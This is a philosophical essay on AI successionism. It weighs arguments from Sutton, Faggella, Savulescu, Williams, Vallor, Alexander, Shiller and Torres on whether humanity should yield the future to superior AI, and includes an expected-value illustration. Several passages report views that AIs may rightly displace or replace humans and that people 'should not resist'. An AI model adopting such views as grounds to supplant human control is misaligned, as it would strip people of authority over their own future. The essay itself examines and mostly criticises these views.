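4. So anyone who favours humans over such an AI merely because they are human is prejudiced, like someone who favours his own race.

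Sutton's remark that there is nothing "sacred about human DNA" and Faggella's joke about 23 chromosomes both express the view that species is morally irrelevant. The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu defended this view more carefully in a 2010 essay on what people would owe to radically enhanced beings. According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Savulescu says that being human is merely a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and that neither matters in itself. He asks readers to imagine discovering that half of humanity is made of silicon. Most of us would not think less of the silicon half, so he concludes that species was never what we cared about.

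The claim that an AI could feel anything is a conjecture. If no AI ever does, preferring humans to AIs is no more a prejudice than preferring humans to cars. Page thought machine consciousness was irrelevant, so it is unclear whom he thought Musk was treating unfairly.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not support replacement. The remedy for racism is to treat people of all races as equals, not to make one race give way to another. Singer wanted people to stop mistreating cows, but he did not propose that cows replace humans. To get from equal treatment to succession, a successionist needs the further premise that beings with more of the valuable property have a stronger claim to the future.

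Savulescu suggests at one point that moral status comes in degrees, and says that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line". But if status depends on degrees of intelligence, people differ in status too, and an argument that likens preferring humans to racism ends up ranking human beings. Grau quotes Savulescu conceding that on such a view "smarter people DO have more of a right to live".

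### Samuel's exchange with Sutton

In her article for Vox, Samuel describes pressing Sutton with an analogy about race. He was silent for nine seconds, then appealed to coexistence and answered that "the dumb people should be okay with that".

In his four-step argument, Sutton only predicted that the most intelligent beings would end up with the power. By saying "should" here, he makes a claim about how the less intelligent ought to feel, which no prediction can establish. He seems to assume that superior intelligence entitles those who have it to a position that everyone else has a duty to accept. He also asks the people with the most to lose to accept this, and he offers them no recourse if they are not okay with it. That is hard to reconcile with his own insistence that change should be voluntary.

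The preference for humans can be read more charitably, as a concern about power. Most people don't mind living alongside others who are much cleverer than they are. Few patients, for example, resent their surgeon's intelligence. But those patients have the same vote and legal rights as the surgeon, and the courts will protect them if the surgeon abuses his position. People can tolerate differences in intelligence because power does not simply follow it, but Sutton predicts that in the long run it will.

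Sutton has also gone beyond coexistence elsewhere. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". Perhaps he has changed his mind, or he hopes for coexistence but would accept extinction. Either way, he cannot use coexistence to defend an outcome in which people disappear. A racial analogy that fails because both groups survive would succeed in that outcome.

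The exchange is weak evidence about successionists in general. The nine seconds of silence may show embarrassment or just careful thought. Other successionists do not rank beings by intelligence. Faggella, for example, cares about consciousness and moral value, so he need not say that clever people deserve more than dull ones. But he would face a similar question about people with less rich inner lives, such as those with severe dementia. He could reasonably answer that every conscious being above some threshold counts equally, but that would remove his reason for thinking that AIs should determine the future instead of sharing it with us.

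### Williams on what matters "to us"

When people talk of a more valuable species, Samuel asks, "more valuable to whom?" The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave much the same reply, at greater length, in a Princeton lecture reported in The Daily Princetonian's *finding humanity in movie aliens* (2002). His essay *The Human Prejudice* contains the full argument. Williams was responding to arguments about animals, particularly Singer's.

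Williams begins with the old idea that human beings have some definite importance in the universe. Many Renaissance humanists thought this importance was very great. Martin Luther thought people were wretched sinners, but that their fall was of the highest concern to God. In Williams's reading, Bertrand Russell also believed in a cosmic scale of importance, but put humanity near the bottom, which made him feel both sorry for himself and rather grand. Williams thinks they were all mistaken to suppose that human life could pass or fail a test of cosmic significance, because "there is no such test".

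People who put humans first may mean only that human beings are "more important to us", not that humans matter most in absolute terms. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are.

Williams then considers the objection that "it's a human being" is no reason, and that a real reason would mention something like consciousness or rationality. He asks why those properties should count when being human does not. One answer is that we value them, but we value being human too. Another is that the world is simply better for containing them. Williams objects that this answer relies again on the cosmic scale, and flatters us by supposing that our own best qualities are "being cheered on by the universe".

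Faggella's appeal to "cosmic questions" and Sutton's to the "best universe" are very vulnerable to this criticism. If Williams is right, then when Faggella and Sutton say that intelligence or consciousness should spread across the Galaxy, they too are reporting what some human beings happen to want.

A successionist could accept this and still hold her view. A critical teaching outline, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, points out that humans who judge that humans are not more important are also judging from a human point of view. Someone might say, "I am a human being, and I value consciousness wherever it occurs, including in machines." Williams cannot accuse her of confusion, because she has not appealed to the point of view of the universe. Grau, who defends Williams, grants that such a person's values have as firm a foundation as a humanist's, though no firmer.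 So Williams's argument prevents a successionist from appealing to the universe to overrule humanists, but it does not show that she ought to share their preference.

She might also appeal to an impartial observer. Many utilitarians decide what would be best by imagining someone who knows about every creature's experiences and cares about them all equally. Williams replies that nobody who uses this method can have thought about what being such an observer would be like. He argues that feeling all the world's suffering at once would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who felt it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that Williams leaves out happiness, and that the world's joys may outweigh its pains. Grau answers that a sane and decent person who took on so much agony would get little comfort from the joys.

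Singer and Savulescu's argument seems to me stronger than Grau's on this point, because being too distressed to judge is different from judging correctly.

But their correction also helps the successionist, since an observer who adds up happiness might well prefer a galaxy full of blissful machines to a planet of moderately content people.

### When the other side can talk

One of Williams's arguments does not apply to AI. He says that preferring humans to animals is unlike racism because oppressed human groups eventually speak for themselves, whereas animals never will. In his view, the only question about animals is how we should treat them, but a white man who thinks that the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced.

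AI systems can already ask for justifications and criticise the ones they get, so nobody can dismiss the comparison with racism on the ground that machines will never do so. This ability doesn't prove that AI systems have interests, because a system trained on human writing could produce a moving plea for its own freedom without wanting anything.

Williams anticipated such a case, though he imagined aliens. His visitors are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He thinks everyone would understand the banner's appeal, which rests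 on loyalty to one's species. We already have this idea but seldom need to state it because no other creature can dispute it.

Williams then considers a harder case, in which the visitors, still fair-minded, conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who has promised to follow only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree with them. If she hesitated, she could not be sure that her reluctance wasn't just another "self-serving prejudice". Williams says the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

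Price asked Sutton nearly the same question, with AIs in place of aliens, and Sutton gave the collaborator's answer. Singer did too. Grau reports that Singer called it fantastic to suppose that a fair judge would ever find our removal necessary, but said that if it were necessary, people should reject tribal instinct and reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest, as a soldier might have good reason to desert. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right.

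The question has since become a slogan. Truthdig used it as the second half of its headline about human and posthuman "teams". In 2026, Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University of Technology who writes about the risks of AI, published an essay on people who welcome the end of humanity. Torres mentions that essay and Samuel's article as signs of how far the word "successionism" has spread.

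The slogan has limits as an argument. Williams's visitors were already here and one side had to give way, whereas no superior AI exists yet, and people who don't want to choose between it and themselves can try not to build it. Loyalty to humanity would also not rule out a milder possibility Williams mentions, in which the two species sign a non-aggression pact and live at a distance.

### Vallor on morality and form of life

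Shannon Vallor goes further than Williams by claiming that morality belongs to a particular form of life. Philosophers use "form of life" for the needs, reactions and shared activities that give a practice its meaning. Promises, for example, matter among creatures who have to rely on one another and can let one another down, and courage would mean little to a being that nothing could hurt.

If Vallor is right, "morally superior AI" is a much stranger idea than "AI that is better at chess". People and machines play chess by the same rules, so we can compare their results, but no single scale of goodness would cover both. An AI might follow human morality more consistently than people do, but it would then be excelling at something it learned from us. Or it might develop a morality suited to its own existence, but then we could not say it had more of the morality we have. Neither possibility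 gives people an obvious reason to let AI replace them.

A successionist can answer that where an idea came from doesn't settle how far it applies. Physics began as a practice of creatures with eyes and hands, but it also describes stars that no one has visited. Savulescu thinks of ethics similarly. For him, the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it, whatever they care about. Williams denied that there could be reasons with no connection to anything a person could come to care about. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, and Vallor's claim depends partly on it. Grau adds that if reasons of Savulescu's kind do exist, one of them might be a reason for human beings to care especially about humanity, just as a parent might have such a reason to care especially about her own child.

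The idea of a shared life also helps answer Savulescu's example of the silicon neighbours. Grau says that when ordinary people talk about human beings, they mean creatures of our own kind, not the biologist's concept. They had this idea long before anyone knew about genes. The silicon neighbours went to school with us and came to our weddings, so we would go on regarding them as human. Faggella's joke about chromosomes therefore fails as a criticism, because hardly anyone loves humanity for its chromosomes.

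Our habits suggest that we care about whether a being is human as well as whether it is conscious and can reason, and that neither concern can be reduced to the other. Savulescu points out that doctors sometimes disconnect the feeding tubes of patients who will never regain consciousness, which suggests to him that we value persons and not human beings as such. Grau replies with the philosopher Cora Diamond's observation that we do not eat our dead. A corpse has no consciousness or reason, yet we treat it as the body of one of us.

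But if something made of silicon can be one of us, Vallor and Grau cannot exclude AIs just for their material. An AI that had grown up in a family and shared its troubles for forty years would have some claim to be one of us, much more than a system that a company trains in a data centre and copies a million times. Vallor's view also doesn't justify cruelty to machines, because humane people would care about any AI that could suffer. Williams notes that the word "humane" covers kindness to animals, and that extending our sympathies beyond our species is itself a human thing to do.

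### Could a racist say the same?

"White people are more important to us" has the same form as Williams's sentence about human beings. If the words "to us" make Williams's sentence respectable, it is hard to see why they would not do the same for the sentence about white people.

Williams's reply is partly historical. He observes that racists have rarely been content to say just "he's black". Once they had to justify themselves, they invented claims about intelligence or character that served to keep them in power. People who defend human rights do not usually rely on invented facts about others. Savulescu objects that this difference is an accident of history, because a racist who made no excuses and simply said he preferred his own kind would still be a racist. Grau thinks Savulescu has misread Williams, who was describing how these attitudes work in practice and admitted that the difference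 did not prove the human preference innocent. Grau's point defends Williams's account of the history, but it does not answer Savulescu's objection about the racist who makes no excuses.

The teaching outline on *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* raises the right question, which is which group loyalties are acceptable. We cannot answer it by appealing to loyalty alone, as Williams concedes when he writes of the lies and violence that often go with loyalty to a group. We need some other standard to distinguish a mother who saves her own child first from a mayor who hires only his cousins.

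One such standard judges a loyalty by how it leads people to treat outsiders. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's education, but she may not steal another girl's place at university. Racism is wrong at least partly because it has victims, who lose their freedom, their livelihoods or their lives. By this standard, it matters a good deal whether the AIs exist yet. If people decline to build a conscious successor, no one exists to be enslaved or turned away, just as a couple who decide against having a third child have not discriminated against that child.

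The defence weakens once conscious AIs exist. Keeping them in permanent servitude merely because they are not human would harm them, and saying "they matter less to us" would resemble what slave owners said to justify slavery. Fear of this outcome is a good reason to be careful about what people build and to treat existing AIs decently. It does not require anyone to hand over the world to them, just as freeing slaves did not require their former owners to die out.

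Grau holds that being human can count morally, but he openly leaves undecided when it counts and by how much. He also allows that a non-human could in some circumstances have a status equal to or higher than a human's. A humanist who goes no further can reject the charge of prejudice, but she cannot yet say what she would owe to an existing machine that was conscious and kind.

### Could an AI say the same?

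An AI could also adapt Williams's sentence to say that AIs are more important to it and its kind, and Williams would have to allow this. He quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Max Stirner, who wrote that the tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Williams thinks that if visitors proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to start debating their rights.

If each side may favour its own, the humanist must accept that people who lost to an AI could not complain that its preference for AIs was a mistake, though they could still say that it had harmed them and that they hated it. But the symmetry helps the successionist even less. The successionist wants *human beings* to take the AI's side, and a machine's preference for machines gives them no reason to do so.

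The comparison with tigers also overlooks that people make AIs. A company that trains an AI has at least some influence over what it ends up caring about, while people did not give tigers their loyalties. If a developer made an AI devoted to its own kind and then asked the rest of us to respect its point of view, he would be asking us to respect something he could have avoided creating.

A more serious difficulty is that "us" may not include everyone humanists want it to include. Williams speaks of people who can discuss their values with one another now. People ten thousand years from now cannot join that discussion, and they may have customs and beliefs that we would find repellent. Someone might feel no closer to them than to a civilisation of AIs. Others might come to love a particular AI so much that they would rather leave the world to it than to any children of their own. Williams's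 argument starts from what human beings care about, so he could not call these people irrational. He could only reply that most of us do not feel as they do. For now that reply is fair, because the argument is about whether most people are *allowed* to prefer human descendants, and a minority's different feelings do not make that preference wrong.

### Territoriality

Some opponents of successionism would rather not justify their preference for humans. They defend what might be called territoriality, the idea that people are entitled to protect themselves, to keep their own part of the universe and to pursue goals simply because they have them. On this view, you may keep your body even if someone proves that its atoms would do more good in another arrangement.

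This territoriality is healthy in some ways. Few people think a man must give up his house to a family who would enjoy it more, and most of us would think someone ill if they agreed to die because a stranger had won an argument. Territoriality also explains why a successionist who lists the wonders of the machine age can leave his audience unmoved, because they never offered to trade what they have, however generous the terms.

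But the founders and employees of AI companies also have goals, including building very powerful AI. If people may pursue their goals without showing that those goals are good, so may AI developers. They can ignore every argument for a human future, just as their critics ignore arguments against one. The AI they build could then claim as much of the universe as it can reach. Without some limit, territoriality favours whoever is strongest. Humans are strongest now, but Sutton and Aguirre both expect that to change.

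The obvious limit on territoriality is that people may defend their own territory but not invade anyone else's. This rule counts against the developers, since a superintelligence would not stay in the data centre where they built it and would affect people who never agreed to take the risk. But the rule applies to everybody, so it needs the kind of general justification that territoriality was supposed to make unnecessary. It may also protect AIs, if they can have interests of their own.

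It would also fail to stop the kind of replacement Aguirre describes. A chief executive who ends up approving whatever her AI adviser proposes has not had her rights violated. If enough people sell their land and companies to machines at a fair price, and let machines make their decisions, humanity could be replaced without anyone's rights being violated. To prevent that, people would have to restrict what each of them may do with their own territory.

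## Could a good enough AI change the critics' answer?

Suppose that engineers built an AI that was certainly conscious, kinder and happier than people, and would take over only if humanity freely agreed. Anthony Aguirre could accept such a handover after a full public discussion. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, may require less. Faggella's interview with him for The Trajectory is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

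Other critics would still reject rule or replacement by a good AI. Teslo wants human beings to go on governing themselves, which even a benevolent ruler would end. Nina Panickssery, in *Why I am not a successionist*, would rather see our actual descendants spread over the planets than a better AI, even if they did so more slowly and with less total welfare. She contrasts our own descent from apes with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet, but the chimps have no reason to be glad of it. If human extinction were nearly inevitable anyway, however, she thinks a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build.

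In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a historical reason for keeping humans in charge. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he argued that people built society and civilisation and are therefore entitled to go on running them. AIs might join the conversation, but it would remain a "human conversation". An AI could not change who built civilisation, however good it became. The Salient agreed with his conclusion but complained that he offered no account of virtue or value to support it. His argument would also weaken over time, because an AI that had helped to run civilisation for five hundred years would have its own history of doing so.

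### Alexander's conditions

Scott Alexander once thought that the disagreement between Page and Musk could not be resolved. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he describes two futures that would put him on opposite sides of it. In the happier one, AIs resemble R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. They live peacefully with people for a while, then settle the galaxy along with some cyborgs, while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. The AIs argue about politics, build monuments and make art as incomprehensible to us as *Ulysses* would be to a caveman. In the other future, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, which he would call "catastrophic" or "basically fine" depending on its features.

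He looks for consciousness first. If it comes with any sufficiently advanced information processing, an AI clever enough to outcompete people will have it. But it may come with only a few kinds of information processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them.

He would also like the successors to be distinct individuals. Millions of copies of GPT already run separately, which is encouraging, but AIs might find a better way to organise themselves. Identical copies working together may also be more like a hive mind than a nation.

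Art and curiosity are uncertain for a different reason. Even the paperclip maker would study physics, because physics helps it make paperclips. But people may make art and music largely to impress one another, and AIs that aren't individuals in the way people are might never feel the need. Music in particular looks like an accidental by-product of how the human brain works. Developers who ruthlessly optimised an AI for one goal might remove both art and curiosity without meaning to.

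If people could merge with AI, the successor might inherit these things from us. Alexander doubts it will happen. Surgeons could already implant swords and guns in people's arms, he says, but it would be a terrible idea. He argues that a calculator in the brain is not much better than one in the hand, and that a real merger would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it might no longer be yours. He also thinks the human half would soon be a burden. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program playing alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing.

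An AI could meet all these conditions and still not satisfy Alexander. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill humanity and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and have consciousness, individuality, hopes and dreams, but he bets that even Page would want to stop them. He adds that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander concludes that rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any comparison of merit, and that he would be most willing to be replaced by an AI that did not use force.

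This differs from Bernard Williams's appeal to loyalty because it gives people no reason to resist a successor that respects their rights. Alexander does not explain why one vast and happy mind would be worse than a billion small ones, and a successionist could object that his list of conditions just favours what is familiar. But anyone deciding whether to hand over the world to a successor, including Alexander, would have trouble recognising a kind of value that no human being has ever known.

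### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella was already discussing what would make a successor worthy in May 2024, in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). TechTarget, a technology publisher, quotes him defining such a successor as a being with "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value" than all of humanity combined.

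The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three qualities. But Alexander's paperclip maker would have more capability, intelligence and staying power than humanity, and hardly anyone would call it worthy. At his symposium, Faggella treated consciousness as central, which rules out the paperclip maker if it feels nothing. He therefore needs either to make consciousness a separate requirement or to show that it comes with intelligence. The philosopher Susan Schneider appears to doubt that it does, since her episode of his podcast, The Trajectory, is subtitled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not".

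Faggella values survival because whatever is valuable about life will be lost if life ends. He told TechTarget that keeping "the torch of life alive" would take an intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions. This is a good reason to want life to spread, but not to want humanity to end, since life can spread while people continue to exist.

When critics ask why humanity should step aside, Faggella answers partly by predicting that it will probably fade out soon after AGI exists. For him, "the bigger question is how do we fade out?" He doubts that people will have much control over this but hopes they can arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If his forecast is right, even Panickssery's argument might support him, because she makes an exception for cases where humanity is almost certain to die out. But Aguirre rejects the forecast. It also creates a problem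 for Faggella's own project, because people who could not control their exit would have difficulty choosing their successors.

His criteria do let him answer anyone who fears a cruel or empty AI, because such an AI would not be a worthy successor. That answer would be reassuring only if somebody tested the AI before the handover and could stop the handover if the AI failed. Joe Carlsmith, a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, avoids this difficulty in The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*. For him the worthy successor is a wiser civilisation, in which AI is a set of tools that help people think more clearly. Aguirre and Carson could accept that view without changing their own.

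### Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis

In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, Vaccari (2019) holds that the only morally compelling answer to his title would be that posthumans would be better off than we are, and he then questions that answer. The philosopher Derek Shiller's 2017 *Bioethics* article, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, bases its whole case for human extinction on it.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including consciousness, creativity and the ability to love.
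2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would produce more well-being if artificial beings used them instead of people.

He concludes that once all this is possible, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give its resources to the new beings.

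Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds, because he rules out both force and suicide. Each generation would have fewer children, or none, and the last people would have their artificial descendants for company. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do, but not that anyone has a duty to take part. He also allows that people may have a right to children of their own, and the species would survive if even a few communities used that right.

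He assumes the first premise, though he briefly argues that if engineers can reproduce what neurons do, they can build creatures that behave as we do. He supports the second by pointing out that evolution selected our ancestors for survival, not happiness, which is why people age, want things they cannot have and are cruel to one another. The philosopher Eric Dietrich makes a similar case in Philosophy Now's *After The Humans Are Gone*. He thinks teaching people to behave better will either fail or require draconian measures.

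The second premise seems the most doubtful in practice. Shiller writes as though designers could pick an AI's traits one by one, even a gambling problem. If Aguirre is right that companies grow their systems without understanding them, nobody can yet do this. The thesis therefore does not support replacing humans with the AIs that companies are building now, and Shiller does not claim that it does.

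He answers three objections. One is that a life without struggle would be shallow. He agrees, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery. Nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that they will value being solvent later. If some hardship is good for a creature, its designers can include it.

Others would rather improve human beings than replace them. Shiller replies that starting afresh is easier than repairing a body and mind that nobody designed for repair. Shiller adds that perfected humans would still need food and space, so the same resources would support fewer good lives.

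A third group values humanity for adding to the world's variety. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be far more varied than people, who have much the same bodies and interests. They might also let most of the Earth return to nature. (In a footnote, he finds it about as plausible that people should also eradicate all animal life and use those resources for artificial beings, which would leave very little of that nature.) If human variety still mattered, he would keep "a token number" of people in small communities.

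### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the Earth can support either ten billion people, each with a welfare of 1, or a trillion AIs. Each AI has a welfare of 2 if it is conscious and 0 if it is not. One rule is to choose whatever gives the greatest expected total, which means multiplying each possible total by its probability. The people's total is 10 billion. If *p* is the probability that the AIs are conscious, their expected total is *p* × 2 trillion. The AIs come out ahead when

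*p* × 2,000,000,000,000 > 10,000,000,000, or *p* > 0.005.

The rule therefore favours replacement once the probability of consciousness passes 0.5 per cent. This threshold is low mainly because the AI population is so large. If each conscious AI had only as much welfare as a person, the threshold would rise to just 1 per cent. It would fall below 0.5 per cent if AIs could matter more than people, a possibility that Eric Schwitzgebel raises in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. He notes that philosophers credit humans with "full moral status", as though no higher status were possible.

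So an opponent who accepts the rule and relies on doubt alone must be more than 99.5 per cent sure that the AIs would feel nothing. Someone who shares Pope Leo XIV's view that AI has no experience might be that sure, but that is a lot of confidence to draw from the present science of consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a prominent sceptic, ties consciousness to biology. But according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he leaves open the possibility that a very different kind of AI could be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive". Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that nobody could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious, but warns that this does not settle the moral question.

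The illustration also gives people a reason to distrust the rule, which requires replacing humanity even when there is a 99 per cent chance that the new population would experience nothing. Most people would refuse that gamble, whatever they thought of AI.

Even someone who keeps the rule has two reasons not to hurry. The first is that evidence about AI consciousness may improve. With a 10 per cent chance that the AIs are conscious, immediate replacement has an expected total of 200 billion. If people could find out first and replace themselves only if the answer was yes, the expected total would be 209 billion, and waiting a century would barely reduce it over a billion years. This supports Alexander's view that people should make a trustworthy successor before they give anything up, though waiting gains nothing if, as Shiller's sceptic holds, the evidence never comes.

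The other reason is that keeping some people alive would insure against the AIs being unconscious, at little loss. Setting aside a hundredth of the Earth's resources would keep 100 million people alive and reduce the AIs' total by 1 per cent. If the AIs then turned out to be unconscious, there would still be conscious beings on Earth. Total extinction is therefore the worse choice even for a person who cares only about totals, unless the last 1 per cent matters more than the risk of an Earth without experience.

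### Rejecting the sum

Waiting and insurance would not satisfy Panickssery or Teslo, because adding up welfare could still favor a world that belongs to AI. They have to deny that anyone should decide the matter this way.

Samuel's question, "more valuable to whom?", suggests how. Welfare is good for whoever has it, and the trillion AIs do not exist, so they lose nothing if people never build them. On this view, people have strong reasons to make existing beings happy but no duty to create happy beings, so humanity does not owe anyone the 2 trillion in the illustration.

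Shiller has a strong reply, based on a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. Continuing to burn coal will change who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live through the hotter centuries will owe their existence to that choice. None of them could complain that it made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. Most people still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, so they must care how well off future people are, whoever those people turn out to be.

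He then argues that if it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, people also have reason to choose a better one at a small sacrifice. The usual distinction between harming and failing to help depends on particular people whose lives get worse or fail to get better, and there are no such people here. Almost every large policy also does both good and harm in the distant future, so people could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

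A critic can accept all this and still reject most of the total, because caring how well off the next generation is does not commit anyone to making it larger. If only welfare per head matters, the comparison in the illustration is between 1 for people and 2 × *p* for AIs, where *p* is the probability that the AIs are conscious and a population without experience counts as 0. Replacement is then better only if *p* is above 50 per cent. Doubt about consciousness therefore becomes a serious objection if greater numbers do not make the world better, though it made little difference when total welfare was compared.

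But if the AIs were certainly conscious, they would still win. A critic who objects unconditionally must also claim that it matters whose future it is. Shiller resists this by extending Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller thinks an artificial child is one of the options, and calls it irrelevant that such children "do not emerge directly from our genitals". But a couple who choose among their own possible children have not agreed that a stranger should have a child instead of them. Panickssery could accept Savulescu's principle and still say that a company's AI is no more her descendant than the llama is the chimp's.

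Critics can also dispute that little would be lost. Many people want grandchildren, or want their language and religion to continue, and even a comfortable extinction would deny them this. Shiller would say that this loss is small compared with the benefit to every artificial generation that follows. That comparison relies on the same sum, so it will not persuade anyone who has rejected it. Shiller regards such attachments as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race, and thinks that denying large obligations to the future is "an extreme view". But critics can accept those obligations and want future generations to have good lives, while also wanting them to be human.

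A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, thinks critics face a dilemma. If they refuse to say what determines value, they leave the future to whoever is strongest, which could eventually be AI. If they do say, replacing humans might turn out to be best by their own standard. The commenter concludes that it is "illegitimate to rule out all possible forms of successionism right now". The argument works well against critics whose standard is happiness or intelligence, but it fails against those who value human life partly because it is ours, since no AI could do better by that standard. Those critics have to accept, as Williams did, that an AI might not share their standard.

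### Why Shapiro changed his mind

Shapiro still accepts much of the reasoning that once convinced him. He borrows Max Tegmark's division of life into three kinds. Trees and insects change only by evolution, people can also learn, and machines could redesign their bodies as well as their minds. Shapiro sees nothing physically special about humans. He expects machines to surpass them in almost every ability that matters, because people always want something better than what they have. But he denies that the replacement of humans follows from the superiority of machines.

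His first reason is that people want to go on living, so there is no money in a replacement for humanity, and "No AI God will get investors." This is true of an AI advertised as the end of the species, but much less true of the systems Aguirre describes, which attract investors by replacing one worker at a time. Shapiro considers a similar possibility, in which people delegate a little more each year until machines run everything, but says only that he isn't convinced.

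He also thinks that technology could just as easily perfect the human form as abolish it. Some people may want to leave their bodies behind, but others might use superintelligence to become "beautiful and healthy as living gods" and like being human more than ever. Shiller would object that this is harder than starting again. The difficulty matters if the aim is to produce the most welfare for a given effort, but people do not usually want to replace their families with ones that would be easier to keep happy.

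Shapiro objects on moral grounds to Faggella's claim that people ought to create a superior being and step aside. He argues that this could be right only if humanity were inferior, unworthy of preservation and irredeemable, and he asks who has the authority to say so. He sees misanthropy behind the idea. Even if machines were superior, he says, inferring that they must take over the cosmos would be a "non sequitur from hell." He also argues that people, for all their faults, try to preserve many other forms of life, whereas machines might be indifferent to life, so humans could be the better judges of what deserves to survive.

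The charge of misanthropy does not fit every successionist. Shiller says that people suffer more than they need to and that other beings could suffer less, but he never says that people are unworthy. A parent can hope her children will be happier than she was without despising herself. Shiller's argument does require that humanity be hard to improve, which is close to "irredeemable", but this is a claim about engineering rather than anyone's character. Shapiro's objection that superiority does not establish entitlement is more damaging. Shiller relies on his principle about future generations to connect the two, so his argument depends on whether that principle covers beings who are nobody's children. Faggella's definition compares an AI with humanity in capability, intelligence, survival and moral value, but surpassing humanity in all four would not by itself give the AI a claim to what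 people already have.

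## Is human replacement a wider aim than successionism, as Émile Torres argues?

David Shapiro hoped technology would perfect people instead of replacing them, but Émile Torres thinks a sufficiently thorough improvement is a replacement. Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, belonged from 2009 to 2019 to the movement they now attack. In October 2026 they complained that the phrase "AI successionism" draws attention to only one of the ways people in Silicon Valley might end our species.

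### Two routes to a posthuman world

Torres's broader term is pro-extinctionism, the view that the human species should disappear, including by giving way to posthumans. Daniel Faggella and Larry Page want engineers to build these posthumans from scratch, as AIs. Torres compares such AIs to an invasive species let loose on an island. Others want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds to computers, and regard the result as a continuation of humanity. Many of them strongly dislike AI successionism, since an AI that displaced humanity would displace them too. Torres expects the two camps to argue in public about which kind of replacement is better, without asking whether humanity should be replaced at all.

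The second camp is also divided. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) contrasts the investor Peter Thiel, who wants to make his body immortal, with Sam Altman, who hopes to live on as software.

Torres is right that "AI successionism" would be the wrong name for a plan to turn everyone into immortal cyborgs, because no AI would have taken humanity's place. It is harder to say whether the people who want this are trying to get rid of humanity.

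### TESCREAL and its critics

Torres attributes pro-extinctionism to what they and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru call the TESCREAL movement. The acronym covers seven overlapping schools of thought:

- Transhumanism, the aim of carrying people past their biological limits.
- Extropianism, which looks forward to many kinds of posthuman mind and to the settlement of space.
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
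- Cosmism, which is nearly the same as extropianism.
- Rationalism, a community that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better.
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, calls TESCREAL the orthodox worldview of Silicon Valley. Torres says its central hope is to create or become posthumans and fill the universe with trillions of digital people. AI companies warn that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and Torres adds that one with TESCREAL goals would almost certainly end our species too.

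The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that Torres mistakes assumptions shared by opponents in a debate for a shared ideology. Republicans and Democrats would look much alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will shape the whole future, but Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

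Torres now defines a TESCREAList as anyone who accepts the TESCREAL worldview, which avoids Brennan's objection. But if wanting posthumans is part of the definition, being an effective altruist or working at an AI company no longer shows that someone is a TESCREAList. Torres has to show that each person accepts the worldview.

However, Brennan's own list of shared assumptions gives Torres some support, because it includes the belief that intelligences descended from humanity "can and should spread across the stars". Brennan does not discuss what would happen to the humans who stayed behind. Brennan concludes that Torres and the TESCREALists disagree only about what utopia should look like, but that is a large disagreement if one side's utopia has no human beings in it.

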